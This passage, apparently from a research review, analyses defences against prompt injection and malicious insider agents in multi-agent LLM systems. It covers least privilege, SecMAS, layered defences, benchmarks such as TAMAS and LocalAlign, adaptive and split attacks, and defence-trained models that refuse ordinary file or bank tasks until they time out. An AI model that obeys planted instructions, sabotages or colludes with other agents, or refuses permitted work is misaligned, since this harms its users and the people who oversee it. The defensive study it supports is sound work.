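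Suppose the sender agent in the sales team has to email one report to the manager. It could open only that report, or it could use a tool that opens every customer file. Only the first option stays within the authority granted for the task, but both carry out a harmless request, so they get the same score on a test that only records whether the agent refused or complied. Li and Zhao cite an earlier study, with no attacker and no defence training, in which agents kept to the minimum authority throughout in fewer than 15% of requests.

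Their remedy is least privilege, an old rule in computer security that gives each component only the permissions its task requires. A program outside the model checks every proposed action against those permissions, then allows it, narrows it or asks a human. They even see this as a reason to remove defence training from the models.

That last step goes too far because Li and Zhao assume the model never sees what the user authorised or where an instruction came from. A developer can write the user's authorisation into the system prompt and label outside text as untrusted, as SecAlign does. Li and Zhao object that such labels require someone to identify the adversarial content in advance, but labelling a supplier's PDF only requires knowing that it came from a supplier. A model may still ignore the label or the authorisation, which is a good reason to supplement training with an outside check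 rather than replace it.

Teams also raise the question, which Li and Zhao leave open, of how authority should pass from one agent to another. If the orchestrator may email anyone and the sender inherits that right, an attacker who fools either of them can email anyone. If the sender inherits nothing, it can't do its job. Somebody has to specify what authority each delegated task requires, which is hard for open-ended tasks.

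*Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) adds that an attacker can split a malicious request into parts that look harmless separately and do harm only when combined, so an agent that handles one part has no reason to refuse it.

### Compounding in a chain and over repeated attempts

A simple calculation shows why people disagree about how much resistant agents are worth. Suppose each of three agents in a chain passes on a planted instruction with probability 0.2, and that their failures are independent. The instruction survives the whole chain with probability

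$$0.2^3 = 0.008$$

or less than once in a hundred attacks. This is the hopeful case for training, because moderately resistant agents make a highly resistant team.

Now suppose that one agent can do the damage alone and that the attacker makes five independent attempts. The agent resists all five with probability $0.8^5$, so it gives way at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67$$

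Training that lowers the rate per attempt from 0.2 to 0.02 greatly reduces this, to about 0.10. But an attacker who can plant text in 100 documents would still have a 0.87 probability of succeeding at least once. A rule that stops the agent from emailing outsiders works no matter how many times the attacker tries.

The hopeful figure of 0.008 also depends heavily on the agents failing independently, but agents that share a backbone model don't. They have the same weights, so a sentence that exploits a weakness in the reader will also work on the coder. Suppose one attack text in five always fools the shared model and the other four never do. Each agent still has a failure rate of 0.2, but a text that gets past the first agent gets past all three. The instruction therefore survives the chain with probability 0.2, which is 25 times the earlier figure.

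The attacker can still improve the odds by making several attempts. With five different texts, the chance that at least one gets through the whole chain is 0.67. If the agents failed independently, it would be about 0.04. Sharing a backbone therefore removes most of the protection of having several agents.

Real teams fall somewhere between these extremes. Agents that share a backbone still have different system prompts and read different messages, and their replies vary from run to run. An attack also has to still work after each agent rewords it. Using several backbones would make the failures less alike, though models trained on similar data may share some weaknesses. Defence training on a shared backbone improves every agent at once, but any weakness it misses remains in all of them.

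### Choosing the answer that most agents support

Least privilege does little about an insider that reports a false answer. Wang and colleagues designed SecMAS for this case. It is an aggregation rule, which the manager agent uses to turn several replies to the same subtask into one. The agents answer without reading one another's replies, so an insider can't persuade the honest agents first, which is how false answers got past the message filters in the debates described earlier.

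An embedding model converts each reply into a list of numbers, arranged so that replies with similar meanings get similar lists. If there are $m$ replies and at most $f$ of them are malicious, SecMAS gives reply $k$ the score

$$S_k = \sum_{l \in N_k} \cos(e_k, e_l)$$

where $e_k$ is the list for reply $k$, $\cos$ measures the similarity of two lists (1 at most), and $N_k$ contains the $m - f - 2$ replies most similar to reply $k$. The manager adopts the reply with the highest score, unchanged.

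With ten agents and two insiders, each reply is compared with its six closest neighbours. Suppose the similarity is 0.9 between honest replies, 0.5 between an honest reply and a malicious one, and 1 between the insiders' identical replies. An honest reply's six closest neighbours are all honest, so it scores 6 × 0.9 = 5.4. A malicious reply's neighbours are the other malicious reply and five honest ones, so it loses with a score of 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.5.

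Wang and colleagues tested this on 500 tasks in education, finance, healthcare, law and news, with two insiders in one group of ten. The insiders used another LLM to improve their replies over 15 rounds against a copy of the system. Under other aggregation rules, the attack success rate reached 100%. When the manager summarised the replies, insiders made the final answer wrong in 61% of news tasks, even when they had no information about the manager's model, its rule or the honest replies. Under SecMAS, the rate was close to zero, even for attacks designed against it.

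This is strong evidence, partly because the attacks were adaptive, but it depends on several assumptions. Most agents have to be honest, and the developer has to set an upper limit on the number of insiders. In the tests, that limit was two, which was the true number. To allow for one insider, the rule also needs at least four coders, because with three, $m - f - 2$ is zero and the rule has no other replies to compare each one with. A company would have to pay for all of these coders on every subtask.

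The honest replies also have to be close to the correct answer. Wang and colleagues prove that if their similarity to it is at least $1 - \epsilon$, the chosen reply's similarity is above $1 - C^2\epsilon$, where

$$C = 1 + 2\sqrt{\frac{m - f - 2}{m - 2f - 1}}$$

For ten agents and two insiders, $C^2$ is about 10. If the honest replies have a similarity of 0.98 to the correct answer, the chosen reply is guaranteed a similarity of at least about 0.80, but at 0.90 the bound gives no useful guarantee. SecMAS did much better in the tests than this bound guarantees, so the practical case for it rests on the experiments.

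Messages can also be worded similarly but disagree on the facts. An embedding model may produce almost identical embeddings for two sales reports that differ in a single figure. The false answers in the targeted attacks differed substantially from the truth, so those tests provide little evidence about an insider that copies an honest report and changes one number.

Finally, each agent in the main tests ran on one of six backbone models, chosen at random. Ten agents on one backbone would be more likely to make the same mistake, and SecMAS would choose that mistake if most of them agreed on it.

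### Four layers around the agents

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, combine several controls in a system that analyses financial documents. It has six agents: an orchestrator and five specialists that retrieve documents, write code, analyse results, check compliance and produce the output. The defence has four parts:

- Agents sign their messages cryptographically and attach a record of which agents contributed to them.
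- Filters check everything that enters or leaves an agent for the wrong format, excessive length or hidden instructions.
- Each agent can use only the tools that its role requires, and the infrastructure enforces this.
- A monitoring agent looks for unusual patterns in the messages.

Paul and Nandy tried 14 types of injection with 50 texts each, using GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and reported the highest rate among the three models. The baseline system had only warnings in its prompts. These were the success rates by the attack's route or target:

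| Defence | User input | Tool outputs | Messages between agents | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Filters | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tools limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Monitoring agent | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy report that the four parts together cut injection success from 31.2% to 4.2%. The four parts added 225 milliseconds of delay, or 4.7% of the usual running time. Limiting tools by role stopped every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role, but about a third of attacks through tool outputs still worked, because an agent can do harm with the tools it is allowed to use.

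Some of the figures are inconsistent. The combined rates in the table average about 3.2% across the 14 attack types, not 4.2%. The result for signed messages is also puzzling. A signature proves which agent sent a message, but an honest agent that an attacker has fooled will still sign the attacker's text. Paul and Nandy say signing prevents three of the four attacks through messages. If the fourth had kept its original 28% success rate, the average for that route would be at least 7%, but they report 2.8%.

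Paul and Nandy used the same attack texts before and after adding the defences, and they acknowledge that an adaptive attacker may do better. They tested one system, with models that are now old. The 4.2% result therefore supports layering defences, but another company should not expect the same rate.

The architecture also relies on learned behaviour more than its description suggests, because one of its filters is a classifier trained to tell instructions from data. The classifier wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless content and may miss injections in unfamiliar formats. Building the defence into the system has therefore partly moved the training problem from the working agents to the filter.

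### The reply from the training side

The insider that reports false sales figures would pass every check in these designs too. It signs its message, uses the right format, touches only permitted tools and sends the figures through the data channel. Design rules can establish where a message came from and limit what it can trigger, but they can't establish whether it is true. SecMAS comes closest to checking this, but only when several agents have done the same work and most of them are right. Otherwise, some agent has to notice that the figures are wrong, and training can make it better at that.

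If a design does use a model to judge content, an attacker can try to fool that model too. The guard agent that Pan and colleagues tested, for example, stopped many attacks but not all.

The case against relying on the agents is also weaker for newer models. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests without added protection, attacks succeeded in 36.1% of cases against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Fable 5 and 0.0% against GPT-5.5. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against taking the 0.0% as evidence of general robustness. In the benchmark that Schneier on Security quoted, attackers who could try repeatedly succeeded against GPT-5.5 about a fifth of the time.

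The two approaches can be combined, and they should work well together because they fail for different reasons. A sentence that fools the agent sending an email has no effect on the mail server's list of permitted addresses, but it might also fool a second agent built on the same backbone model.

Training can also protect the honest majority that SecMAS relies on. Suppose ten honest agents read the same poisoned document and each follows it with probability 0.2. If they fail independently, the probability that five or more give the attacker's answer is 0.03. If they share a backbone and always fail together, that probability is 0.2, and SecMAS chooses the attacker's answer whenever they fail. Training that lowers each agent's probability of failing to 0.02 also lowers the probability in this worst case to 0.02.

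Neither Wang and colleagues nor Paul and Nandy compared ordinary agents with defence-trained ones inside their designs, so the size of the benefit in practice is unknown. A company can limit its models' tools and separate data from instructions even if it can't fine-tune the models. It should keep both protections if it can fine-tune them, since an attacker who can try often enough is likely to trigger even a rare failure.

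## What defence training costs in task performance and cooperation

Adding defence training to a well-designed system makes sense only if the trained agents can still do their work. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) conclude that defence training "systematically destroys agent competence". Some of the agents in their experiments performed very poorly, but one of the methods they tested did almost no damage, so the problem may be how the other methods train a model.

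### First steps and finished tasks

Li and Zhao ran small open models on the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo and allowed ten steps for each task. The tool results contained no real attacks, but each had a 30% chance of containing an added phrase that sounded like one. These were the results:

| Model | Defence training | Valid first step | Completed | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 96.9% | 86.6% | 13.4% |
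| Llama-3-8B | StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% | 19.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% | 36.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta-SecAlign | 94.8% | 85.6% | 14.4% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 97.9% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| Mistral-7B | StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% | 85.6% |
| Mistral-7B | SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% | 99.0% |

At the first step, an agent has read only its standing instructions and the user's task, so the added phrases can't have caused a failure there. Models trained with StruQ usually wrote output that the software couldn't parse as an action, while models trained with SecAlign often refused. In one task, the user wanted the quarterly report from a documents folder. The undefended Llama listed the files and found the report in two steps. The SecAlign version replied that it couldn't access files, although its instructions listed tools for file access.

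In their abstract, Li and Zhao compare a 99% timeout rate after defence training with 13% for undefended models, but the first figure is for Mistral and the second is for Llama. SecAlign doubled Mistral's timeout rate from 49.5% to 99% and raised Llama's from 13.4% to 36.1%. These are still large increases, and the number of tasks Mistral completed fell from 49 to one.

Meta-SecAlign completed 83 tasks, one fewer than the undefended Llama-3. But Meta-SecAlign was built on Llama-3.1, and Li and Zhao give no completion rate for that model without the defence. If Llama-3.1 is better at using tools than Llama-3, the true loss is larger than one task.

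In a further run, Li and Zhao put the tool results in the section for untrusted data, as the method's developers intended, and Meta-SecAlign completed 87 tasks. Meta-SecAlign trains a model to finish the user's task without comment, but Li and Zhao still count this result against the method because the model never refused or warned about the added phrases.

The completion rates probably overstate how well all these agents did. For every model, the completed and timed-out tasks add up to 100%, so no run was recorded as ending with a wrong result. A task seems to have counted as completed whenever the agent declared itself finished. The StruQ version of Llama finished 40 tasks within two steps, although its first step was valid in only 22. In at least 18 tasks, then, its only valid step must have been declaring the task finished, and it can't have used a tool. Chen and colleagues measured Meta-SecAlign's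 task performance with AgentDojo's own checks on the mailbox or bank account, so their figures are better evidence that it preserves an agent's abilities.

### How a refusal becomes a timeout

The software that runs an agent usually treats a refusal or an unreadable action as a recoverable error, so it reports the failure to the model and prompts it again. In the quarterly report task, the SecAlign version of Llama gave the same refusal at every step until it ran out of steps.

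A loop can also start partway through a task. One user asked the agent to transfer $500 to savings if the account held more than $1,000. The SecAlign version of Mistral found a balance of $1,247.50, then replied nine times that it couldn't proceed with financial transactions. Failures like this must have been common, since this model took a valid first step in 52 tasks and completed only one.

Li and Zhao argue that retrying doesn't help because the trained model's failures are systematic. A simple calculation supports them. The SecAlign version of Llama refused at the first step in 47.4% of tasks. If each new attempt had the same independent chance of a refusal, the probability of ten refusals in a row would be

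$$0.474^{10} \approx 0.0006$$

Yet 36.1% of its tasks timed out. Whether the model refuses must therefore depend mostly on the task, and asking again changes little. Li and Zhao may have made this worse by having the models always choose the most probable next word, which made a nearly identical prompt likely to get a nearly identical reply. Some randomness, or a retry message that restates which tools are available, might break some of the loops.

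In a team, these losses compound. If three agents in a chain each finish 86.6% of their jobs and fail independently, the chain finishes 65% of its work. If each finishes 63.9%, as Llama did after SecAlign, the chain finishes 26%. An orchestrator could reassign the refused step to another agent, but an agent with the same backbone model would probably refuse it too.

### A version of SecAlign that rewards refusing

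Li and Zhao trained their own SecAlign models on 30,000 preference pairs. In one example, the user asks for a list of a file's contents, and the file contains a command to delete everything. The preferred reply states that the file seems to contain adversarial instructions and that the model can't execute them, but it doesn't list the contents.

The original SecAlign rewards answering the user's instruction, and Chen and colleagues exclude defences that detect an attack and then refuse. A model trained on thousands of examples where refusing is the right answer may well start refusing ordinary requests for files, so some of the first-step refusals could come from Li and Zhao's version of the method.

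Even so, the original version severely impaired Llama-3.3-70B by teaching it to ignore the last instruction. The two versions seem to have damaged their agents in different ways, and both problems came from the training examples.

### The 350 hard prompts

For a second test, Li and Zhao began with 1,000 prompts, half of them attacks and half harmless. They ran six models on all of them and kept 350 of the prompts for a harder set:

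- 160 attacks that an undefended model refused and a defence-trained model carried out
- 129 attacks that got past several of the defended models
- 61 harmless prompts, mostly technical documentation, of a kind that undefended models handled and defended models refused

On this set, the undefended Llama-3 refused 82.7% of the attacks and none of the harmless prompts. After StruQ, it refused 37.4% of the attacks and 70.5% of the harmless prompts. After SecAlign, it refused 26.7% of the attacks and 24.6% of the harmless prompts. The undefended Mistral refused only 12.8% of the attacks. StruQ raised this to 18.0% and SecAlign lowered it to 6.6%, and both made the model refuse many harmless prompts.

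These rates don't measure how often defence training makes a model worse, because Li and Zhao chose prompts on which it had already done so. They acknowledge that the set is meant to show what kinds of failure occur, and it does this well. The StruQ version refused documentation that explained how to "ignore" differences in spacing between two files. The SecAlign version accepted instructions to "override" a timeout setting but refused a passage on how to "bypass" certificate checks during software development, so it seems to have reacted to suspicious words mainly when the subject was security.

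Meta-SecAlign appears in the same table with a false-refusal rate of 0.2%. This figure comes from the full set of 1,000 prompts, where Meta-SecAlign refused one of the 500 harmless prompts and undefended Llama-3.1 refused three. When Li and Zhao put the prompts in the section for untrusted data, Meta-SecAlign's rate rose to 3.6%. The 0.2% can't be a share of the 61 hard prompts, since a single refusal among those would be 1.6%. The table therefore compares Meta-SecAlign on an ordinary mix of prompts with other methods on prompts chosen for their difficulty. Its low rate is a good sign for everyday use, but doesn't establish that it would handle the 61 hard prompts any better.

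### Harmful requests as a test of injection training

Many of the attacks in this set are harmful requests from the user. In one, the user claims to be testing the software and tells the agent to delete somebody's account. Undefended Llama-3 asked for proof of authorisation, while the StruQ version deleted the account.

Chen and colleagues assume that whoever writes the instruction is honest, so an agent that deletes the account is following an instruction it was trained to trust. The result therefore gives no evidence about how well these methods stop injections, although Li and Zhao treat it as a failure of the defence.

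Whether injection training weakens a model's existing refusals still matters, since a company's agents may face both kinds of attack. The most useful figures are for Meta-SecAlign on all 500 attacks, because nobody selected those prompts by outcome. Undefended Llama-3.1 refused 79.6% of them and the trained model refused 68.0%, or about 58 fewer. However, Li and Zhao report exactly 79.6% again for the trained model when the attacks were in the untrusted section. Either this is a coincidence or one of the figures is in the wrong place.

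### Skipping the second question

In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested StruQ and SecAlign models on inputs that contained no attacks, to find out what rules the models had actually learned. The team includes Li and Zhao, so the two studies are not independent.

In the first test, the model answers two multiple-choice questions in one prompt. Suppose the first asks which planet is the largest and the second asks which gas plants absorb. Undefended Mistral gives a letter for each. After SecAlign, the typical reply gives a letter for the planet and nothing for the gas. Li and colleagues count a missing answer as a refusal. On MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, the refusal rates were:

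| Model | Defence training | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | None | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3 | StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama-3 | SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral | None | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral | StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

The Llama results are hard to interpret because Li and colleagues put the second question in the section for untrusted data, where these methods teach a model to ignore questions. An ideal model would still have answered both questions, as the system prompt instructed, but skipping the second is an understandable mistake. For Mistral, both questions were part of the same trusted instruction, so skipping the second can't be explained this way.

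The undefended rates seem to come from questions asked one at a time, so they are a weak comparison for two-question prompts. In another test, which avoids this problem, Li and colleagues gave Mistral 173 prompts with five questions each. The undefended model kept answering throughout, while the StruQ version answered far less often from the second question onwards.

This kind of failure would be easy to miss in a team of agents. An orchestrator might ask the coder to compute sales figures and then check them against last year's. A coder with this habit would return correct figures but skip the check, and nothing in its reply would look like a refusal.

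### Trigger words and unfamiliar topics

The next test used 113 harmless prompts, each containing three words that are common in attacks. Li and colleagues report that a single such word can raise false refusals by up to 50%. LakeraGuard, a commercial filter that checks prompts before a model reads them, had the largest increase, flagging 58.5% of these prompts compared with 9.1% of ordinary ones.

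Even for the filter, the trigger words explain only part of the gap, because the ordinary prompts were different texts. When Li and colleagues deleted the trigger words from the 113 prompts, LakeraGuard still flagged 47.7%. ProtectAI's filter depended much more on the words, and its flagging rate fell from 53.9% to 23.8%. Guards therefore over-refuse too, and a company that chooses one to avoid the side effects of fine-tuning may block just as much legitimate work.

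The fine-tuned models were much less sensitive. Undefended Llama flagged eight of the 113 prompts, compared with 14 after StruQ and 18 after SecAlign. Mistral flagged three before training, 17 after StruQ and none after SecAlign. The models only had to say whether each prompt was an injection, so a model that wrongly said yes might still carry out the request if asked to.

Li and colleagues also claim that defence training harms performance on topics outside the training data. Average accuracy on science, general knowledge and competition mathematics fell from 31.6% to 22.4% for Llama after SecAlign, and from 23.3% to 10.1% for Mistral. But these averages reuse accuracy scores from the two-question prompts, so unanswered second questions account for much of the drop. Li and colleagues also did not compare familiar topics with unfamiliar ones.

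Accuracy on first questions is more informative. Mistral's MMLU score on these fell from 45.5% to 30.8% after SecAlign, although it answered nearly all of them. Position can't explain this loss. Meta-SecAlign's training avoids it, at least in a larger model, since Llama-3.3-70B's MMLU score fell only from 86.3% to 85.9%.

### Cooperation in a simulated laboratory

All of these tests used single agents. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) studied cooperation directly in a simulated chemistry laboratory. A manager agent assigned work to five specialists and a technician that operated a robot. After the agents had started, one specialist received a malicious message designed to make the robot wreck the laboratory. The study ran each of 12 versions of the message three times for every combination of model and defence.

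Two of the four defences tested were safety instructions in the system prompt. The passive instruction told agents to beware of suspicious messages, and the active one also told them to warn other agents. The other two defences were "vaccines", false memories of receiving a malicious request on an unrelated subject. In the passive vaccine, the agent had refused the request, and in the active one it had also alerted the others.

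To measure cooperation, Peigné and colleagues took 30 agents from the middle of normal runs and sent them six harmless but unusual instructions. The table shows how often the laboratory survived and how often agents accepted the harmless instructions, as an average over five OpenAI models and for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o:

| Defence | Survived, average | Accepted, average | Survived, GPT-4o | Accepted, GPT-4o |
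|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% | 80.6% | 91.7% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% | 100% | 26.1% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% | 100% | 16.7% |
| Passive memory | 83.3% | 87.5% | 100% | 91.7% |
| Active memory | 90.0% | 87.6% | 94.4% | 92.2% |

With the active instruction, GPT-4o resisted every attack but also rejected five out of six harmless requests. A planted memory protected it about as well without making it less cooperative, so only the instructions reduced cooperation. However, the passive memory did not protect GPT-4o-mini, and both instructions made GPT-3.5 easier to attack.

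Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that whether an agent accepts odd requests is only a rough measure of its cooperation. An agent that asks for confirmation before doing something unusual could count as uncooperative, even though asking would be sensible in a laboratory. They suggest that future work measure what the whole team achieves.

None of the four defences changes a model's weights, so the study doesn't show how much fine-tuning reduces cooperation. It does show that two defences can stop a similar share of attacks but have very different effects on ordinary teamwork. Tests that measure only attacks would not detect such effects in a fine-tuned team either.

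The planted memories may also suggest what kind of training would work. Each one shows the agent a specific bad request and a good response, much like a training example, whereas the instructions are a general warning to be suspicious. This gives some reason to hope that training on specific examples won't make agents uncooperative. The comparison is limited, though, because a memory only adds text to the model's context, while training on thousands of examples changes how the model reads every message.

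After the joint training by Chen, Wang and colleagues, teams were somewhat more likely to refuse harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. The increase was much smaller than the one that safety instructions caused in GPT-4o. This is the closest measurement for a fine-tuned team, but the prompts came from a user, so they don't test whether agents still accept unusual requests from one another.

### Ordinary fine-tuning can undo refusals

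Training for task performance can also make models less safe. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, trained models on harmless examples of browsing the web or writing code. The models became better agents but also carried out more harmful requests.

After training on web tasks, Llama-3.1-8B completed 22.4% of the benign tasks in one benchmark, up from 2.4%. It also carried out 61.9% of a separate set of 63 harmful web tasks, up from 23.8%, and refused 7.9%, down from 31.8%. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a commercial model, changed similarly after training on code. Its success rate on benign tasks rose from 50.8% to 83.9%, and its refusal rate on harmful tasks fell from 19.9% to 3.2%.

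Part of the rise in completed harmful tasks comes from greater competence, since an agent that can hardly use a browser fails at harmful tasks too. Qwen2.5-7B completed only 3.0% of the benign web tasks before training. After training, it completed four times as many harmful tasks, even though its refusal rate on them rose from 3.2% to 12.7%. Hahm and colleagues write that fine-tuning consistently lowers refusal rates, but on web tasks it did so for only one of their three models.

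After training, Llama carried out 66.1% of risky code tasks, up from 43.4%, and its refusals fell from 15.2% to 2.6%. Its success rate on benign tasks stayed at 71.8%, so the training seems to have made the model less cautious without making it more capable on them.

Hahm and colleagues traced the change to the first words of a reply. The original Llama began every refusal of a harmful web task with "I cannot", and training made such openings much less likely. When the researchers forced the trained model to begin its replies with "I can't", it refused all the harmful web tasks, but its success on benign ones fell from 22.4% to 10.3%.

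Searching for a good opening gave better results. Another model proposed 100 openings in rounds, and a program scored each by adding the refusal rate on harmful tasks to the success rate on benign ones. The best openings raised refusals by an average of 68.3 percentage points on web tasks and 44.6 on code, and lowered success on benign tasks by only 1.8. This method doesn't change the weights either, but the results suggest that a defence reduces task performance less when its designer selects for useful work as well as refusals.

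The order of training may matter for a company that wants to harden its agents. If it buys a defence-trained model and then fine-tunes it on its own sales reports, the fine-tuning could weaken the model's defences. Hahm and colleagues tested harmful requests and did not start from models trained against injections, so nobody knows how quickly resistance to injections would fade. Repeating the attack tests after every round of fine-tuning, even those unrelated to security, would be prudent.

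Their findings also suggest another explanation for Meta-SecAlign's lower refusal rate in Li and Zhao's test. If training on harmless web tasks can make a model refuse less, training on recipes and the history of yoga might do the same. To separate this effect from that of learning to resist injections, a researcher could fine-tune a second copy of the model on the same examples without the injections.

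### Costs of a recipe and costs of resistance

The worst losses come from particular training recipes. Varying the position of the injections undid most of SecAlign's damage, so a model can resist injections without ignoring the last thing its user says. Nearly half of Li and Zhao's SecAlign runs began with a refusal, but none of their Meta-SecAlign runs did. AdvEvo-MARL, which rewarded its agents for correct answers as well as safe ones, changed their accuracy by only a few points in either direction. If an agent collapses after defence training, its developer should check the training examples first.

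Fine-tuning for any purpose may make a model somewhat less likely to refuse malicious users. Developers can probably reduce this effect by adding examples of harmful requests and good refusals to the training data, though none of these studies tried this with an injection defence.

A third problem may remain however the agent is trained, because some malicious messages look exactly like legitimate ones. Suppose the coder in the sales team receives 1,000 requests for customer records, of which ten come from an attacker who has learned how the team writes. Eight of the attacker's requests are worded the same as 40 legitimate ones. Training the coder to refuse requests with that wording stops the eight attacks but also blocks the 40 legitimate requests, while training it to accept them lets all eight attacks through. Better training examples can't help the coder tell identical messages apart.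 It needs other information, such as proof of who sent the request or a record of what the user authorised.

Defence training should do little harm to how an agent handles a supplier's PDF, which rarely contains legitimate instructions for it. The harm is likely to be greater for messages between agents, which need to send one another instructions and corrections. An agent that has learned to resist a dishonest colleague may also reject a correction from an honest one. The size of this effect in practice is unknown, because no study has yet put defence-trained agents in a team like Peigné and colleagues' laboratory and counted the reasonable requests they refuse.

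## Whether resistance carries over to attacks not used in training

Defence training costs money and may make agents less cooperative, so it is worth doing only if the agents keep resisting when attackers change their methods. Supporters hope that an agent learns a general habit, such as never following instructions in a supplier's PDF, while critics expect it to learn little beyond the attacks in its training data.

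Suppose the reader agent has trained on PDFs that contain a plain order to email the customer records. There are four ways to test what it learned, and they get roughly harder to pass:

- New wording: a PDF contains the same order in different words.
- New family of attack: the attacker uses another technique, such as disguising the order as an error report.
- New point of entry or topology: the order arrives in a colleague's message, or the company changes who reads whose messages.
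- Adaptive attack: the attacker tries texts on the trained agent, or on a copy of it, and revises them until one works.

### Chat refusals inside a team

In *TAMAS*, Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025) measured how well models' ordinary refusal training holds up in multi-agent systems, without adding defence training. Their benchmark has 300 attacks on five teams of four agents working in education, finance, healthcare, law and news. The ten backbone models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, two versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash, and five open models from the DeepSeek, Mixtral, Qwen and Llama families.

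The main tests used three ways of organising a team. An orchestrator assigned the work, the agents took turns in a fixed order, or each agent chose who went next. These are the average attack success rates over the ten models:

| Attack | Orchestrator | Fixed order | Agents choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction added to the user's request | 81.8% | 78.6% | 67.6% |
| False claim of authority in the request | 78.2% | 80.2% | 82.0% |
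| Instruction hidden in a tool result | 27.4% | 56.4% | 51.8% |
| One agent that sabotages the work | 43.6% | 47.4% | 47.4% |
| Agents that collude | 4.2% | 13.0% | 2.8% |
| Agents that contradict each other | 9.8% | 23.2% | 14.4% |

The agents rarely refused malicious instructions. Under the orchestrator, they refused 1.8% of those added to the user's request. In one run, an agent flagged a request to delete all quiz records as potentially malicious and then deleted them.

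Under the orchestrator, none of the 500 collusion runs ended in a refusal, so the low rates for collusion don't mean that the agents resisted it. Nearly all the runs counted as failed attempts, often because one colluding agent did its part and the other didn't.

Topology strongly affected how often some models refused. When the user's request contained a malicious instruction, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite refused 68% of the time if the agents chose who went next, 52% if they went in a fixed order and 4% if an orchestrator assigned the work. GPT-4o refused at most 8% of the time in any of the three topologies. An orchestrator breaks a request into smaller jobs, which may look less suspicious to the agents that receive them, though Kavathekar and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

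All ten models are now old, and newer ones may do better. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 resisted nearly all the fixed injections in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests. But the same model's refusal rate fell from 68% to 4% when it joined a different kind of team, so it isn't safe to assume that results from testing an agent alone hold for the system.

### The same harmful action by three routes

In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors*, Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025) built five multi-agent systems for jobs such as planning trips and writing code, and compiled a list of 238 harmful actions. They compared attacks that tried to get each action done through an insider, the user's request or a corrupted tool.

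With Llama-3.1-70B, the insider succeeded in 81.7% of cases, the altered request in 64.1% and the corrupted tool in 30.9%. With Qwen3, the three rates were 40.1%, 40.6% and 37.6%. A test using only corrupted tools would have ranked Llama as the safer model, although the insider succeeded about twice as often against it.

Part of the insider's advantage comes from the scoring. Nöther and colleagues let each agent play the insider in turn and counted the attack as successful if it worked from any position. The other two attacks used a fixed sentence and did not get these extra attempts. The insider also ran on the same model as its victims, so a more capable model made the attacker more capable too.

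These agents had no defence training either. Sha and colleagues did train an agent, but only against malicious users, and it became easier to attack through tool results. This is the clearest evidence on whether trained resistance carries over to a new point of entry.

A guard agent doesn't need training on attack examples, so it can't overfit to them. In Nöther and colleagues' tests, an untrained guard that read the messages and stopped suspicious runs lowered the insider's success rate by 27% to 63%, depending on the model. It helped least in debates, lowering the rate by 10% to 33%. The harmful actions there included spreading false information, which a guard can't easily tell from an honest mistake.

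### Injections with nearly the right answer

Meta-SecAlign's training examples contain an instruction unrelated to the user's task, such as the question about yoga in a request for a recipe. Gong, Wang and Liu (2026) suspected in *LOCALALIGN* that these examples make the training too easy. An attacker who wants a shopping assistant to recommend a different product needs only a small change to the right answer.

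In one example, a user asks whether a forecast indicates a sunny or cloudy day, and the correct answer is "True". A typical Meta-SecAlign injection is a multiplication problem whose answer is 98. LocalAlign's injection is a question about whether the forecast suggests rain, and its answer is "False". Both are wrong answers to the user's question, but "False" is much closer to the correct one.

LocalAlign starts with Meta-SecAlign's training. A model then writes one injection for each example that suits the same data and kind of task but needs a different answer. Training continues with DPO, with more weight on the harder examples:

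$$\beta_i = \beta_0 \exp\left(\tanh\frac{\mu - m_i}{s}\right)$$

Here $m_i$ is the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one in example $i$, and $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of this margin in the current batch. With $\beta_0$ at 0.1, $\beta$ is 0.21 for an example whose margin is one standard deviation below the mean and 0.05 for one that is one standard deviation above. At the start of training, the harder example therefore changes the weights about 4.6 times as strongly. The tanh keeps extreme examples from dominating.

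The tests used several kinds of hand-written attack on data sets that were not in the training data. For each data set, Gong and colleagues reported the most successful kind. They also used PISmith, a separate model that learns by reinforcement learning to attack the defended model. The attack success rates, with Llama-3.1-8B for the hand-written attacks, were:

| Test | No defence | Meta-SecAlign | LocalAlign |
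|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents (HotpotQA) | 74.0% | 44.0% | 8.0% |
| Questions about scientific papers (Qasper) | 83.0% | 45.0% | 7.0% |
| An agent with tools (InjecAgent) | 81.1% | 13.5% | 0.0% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 90.4% | 8.2% | 0.0% |
| PISmith, average of HotpotQA and Qasper | 97.0% | 65.0% | 25.5% |

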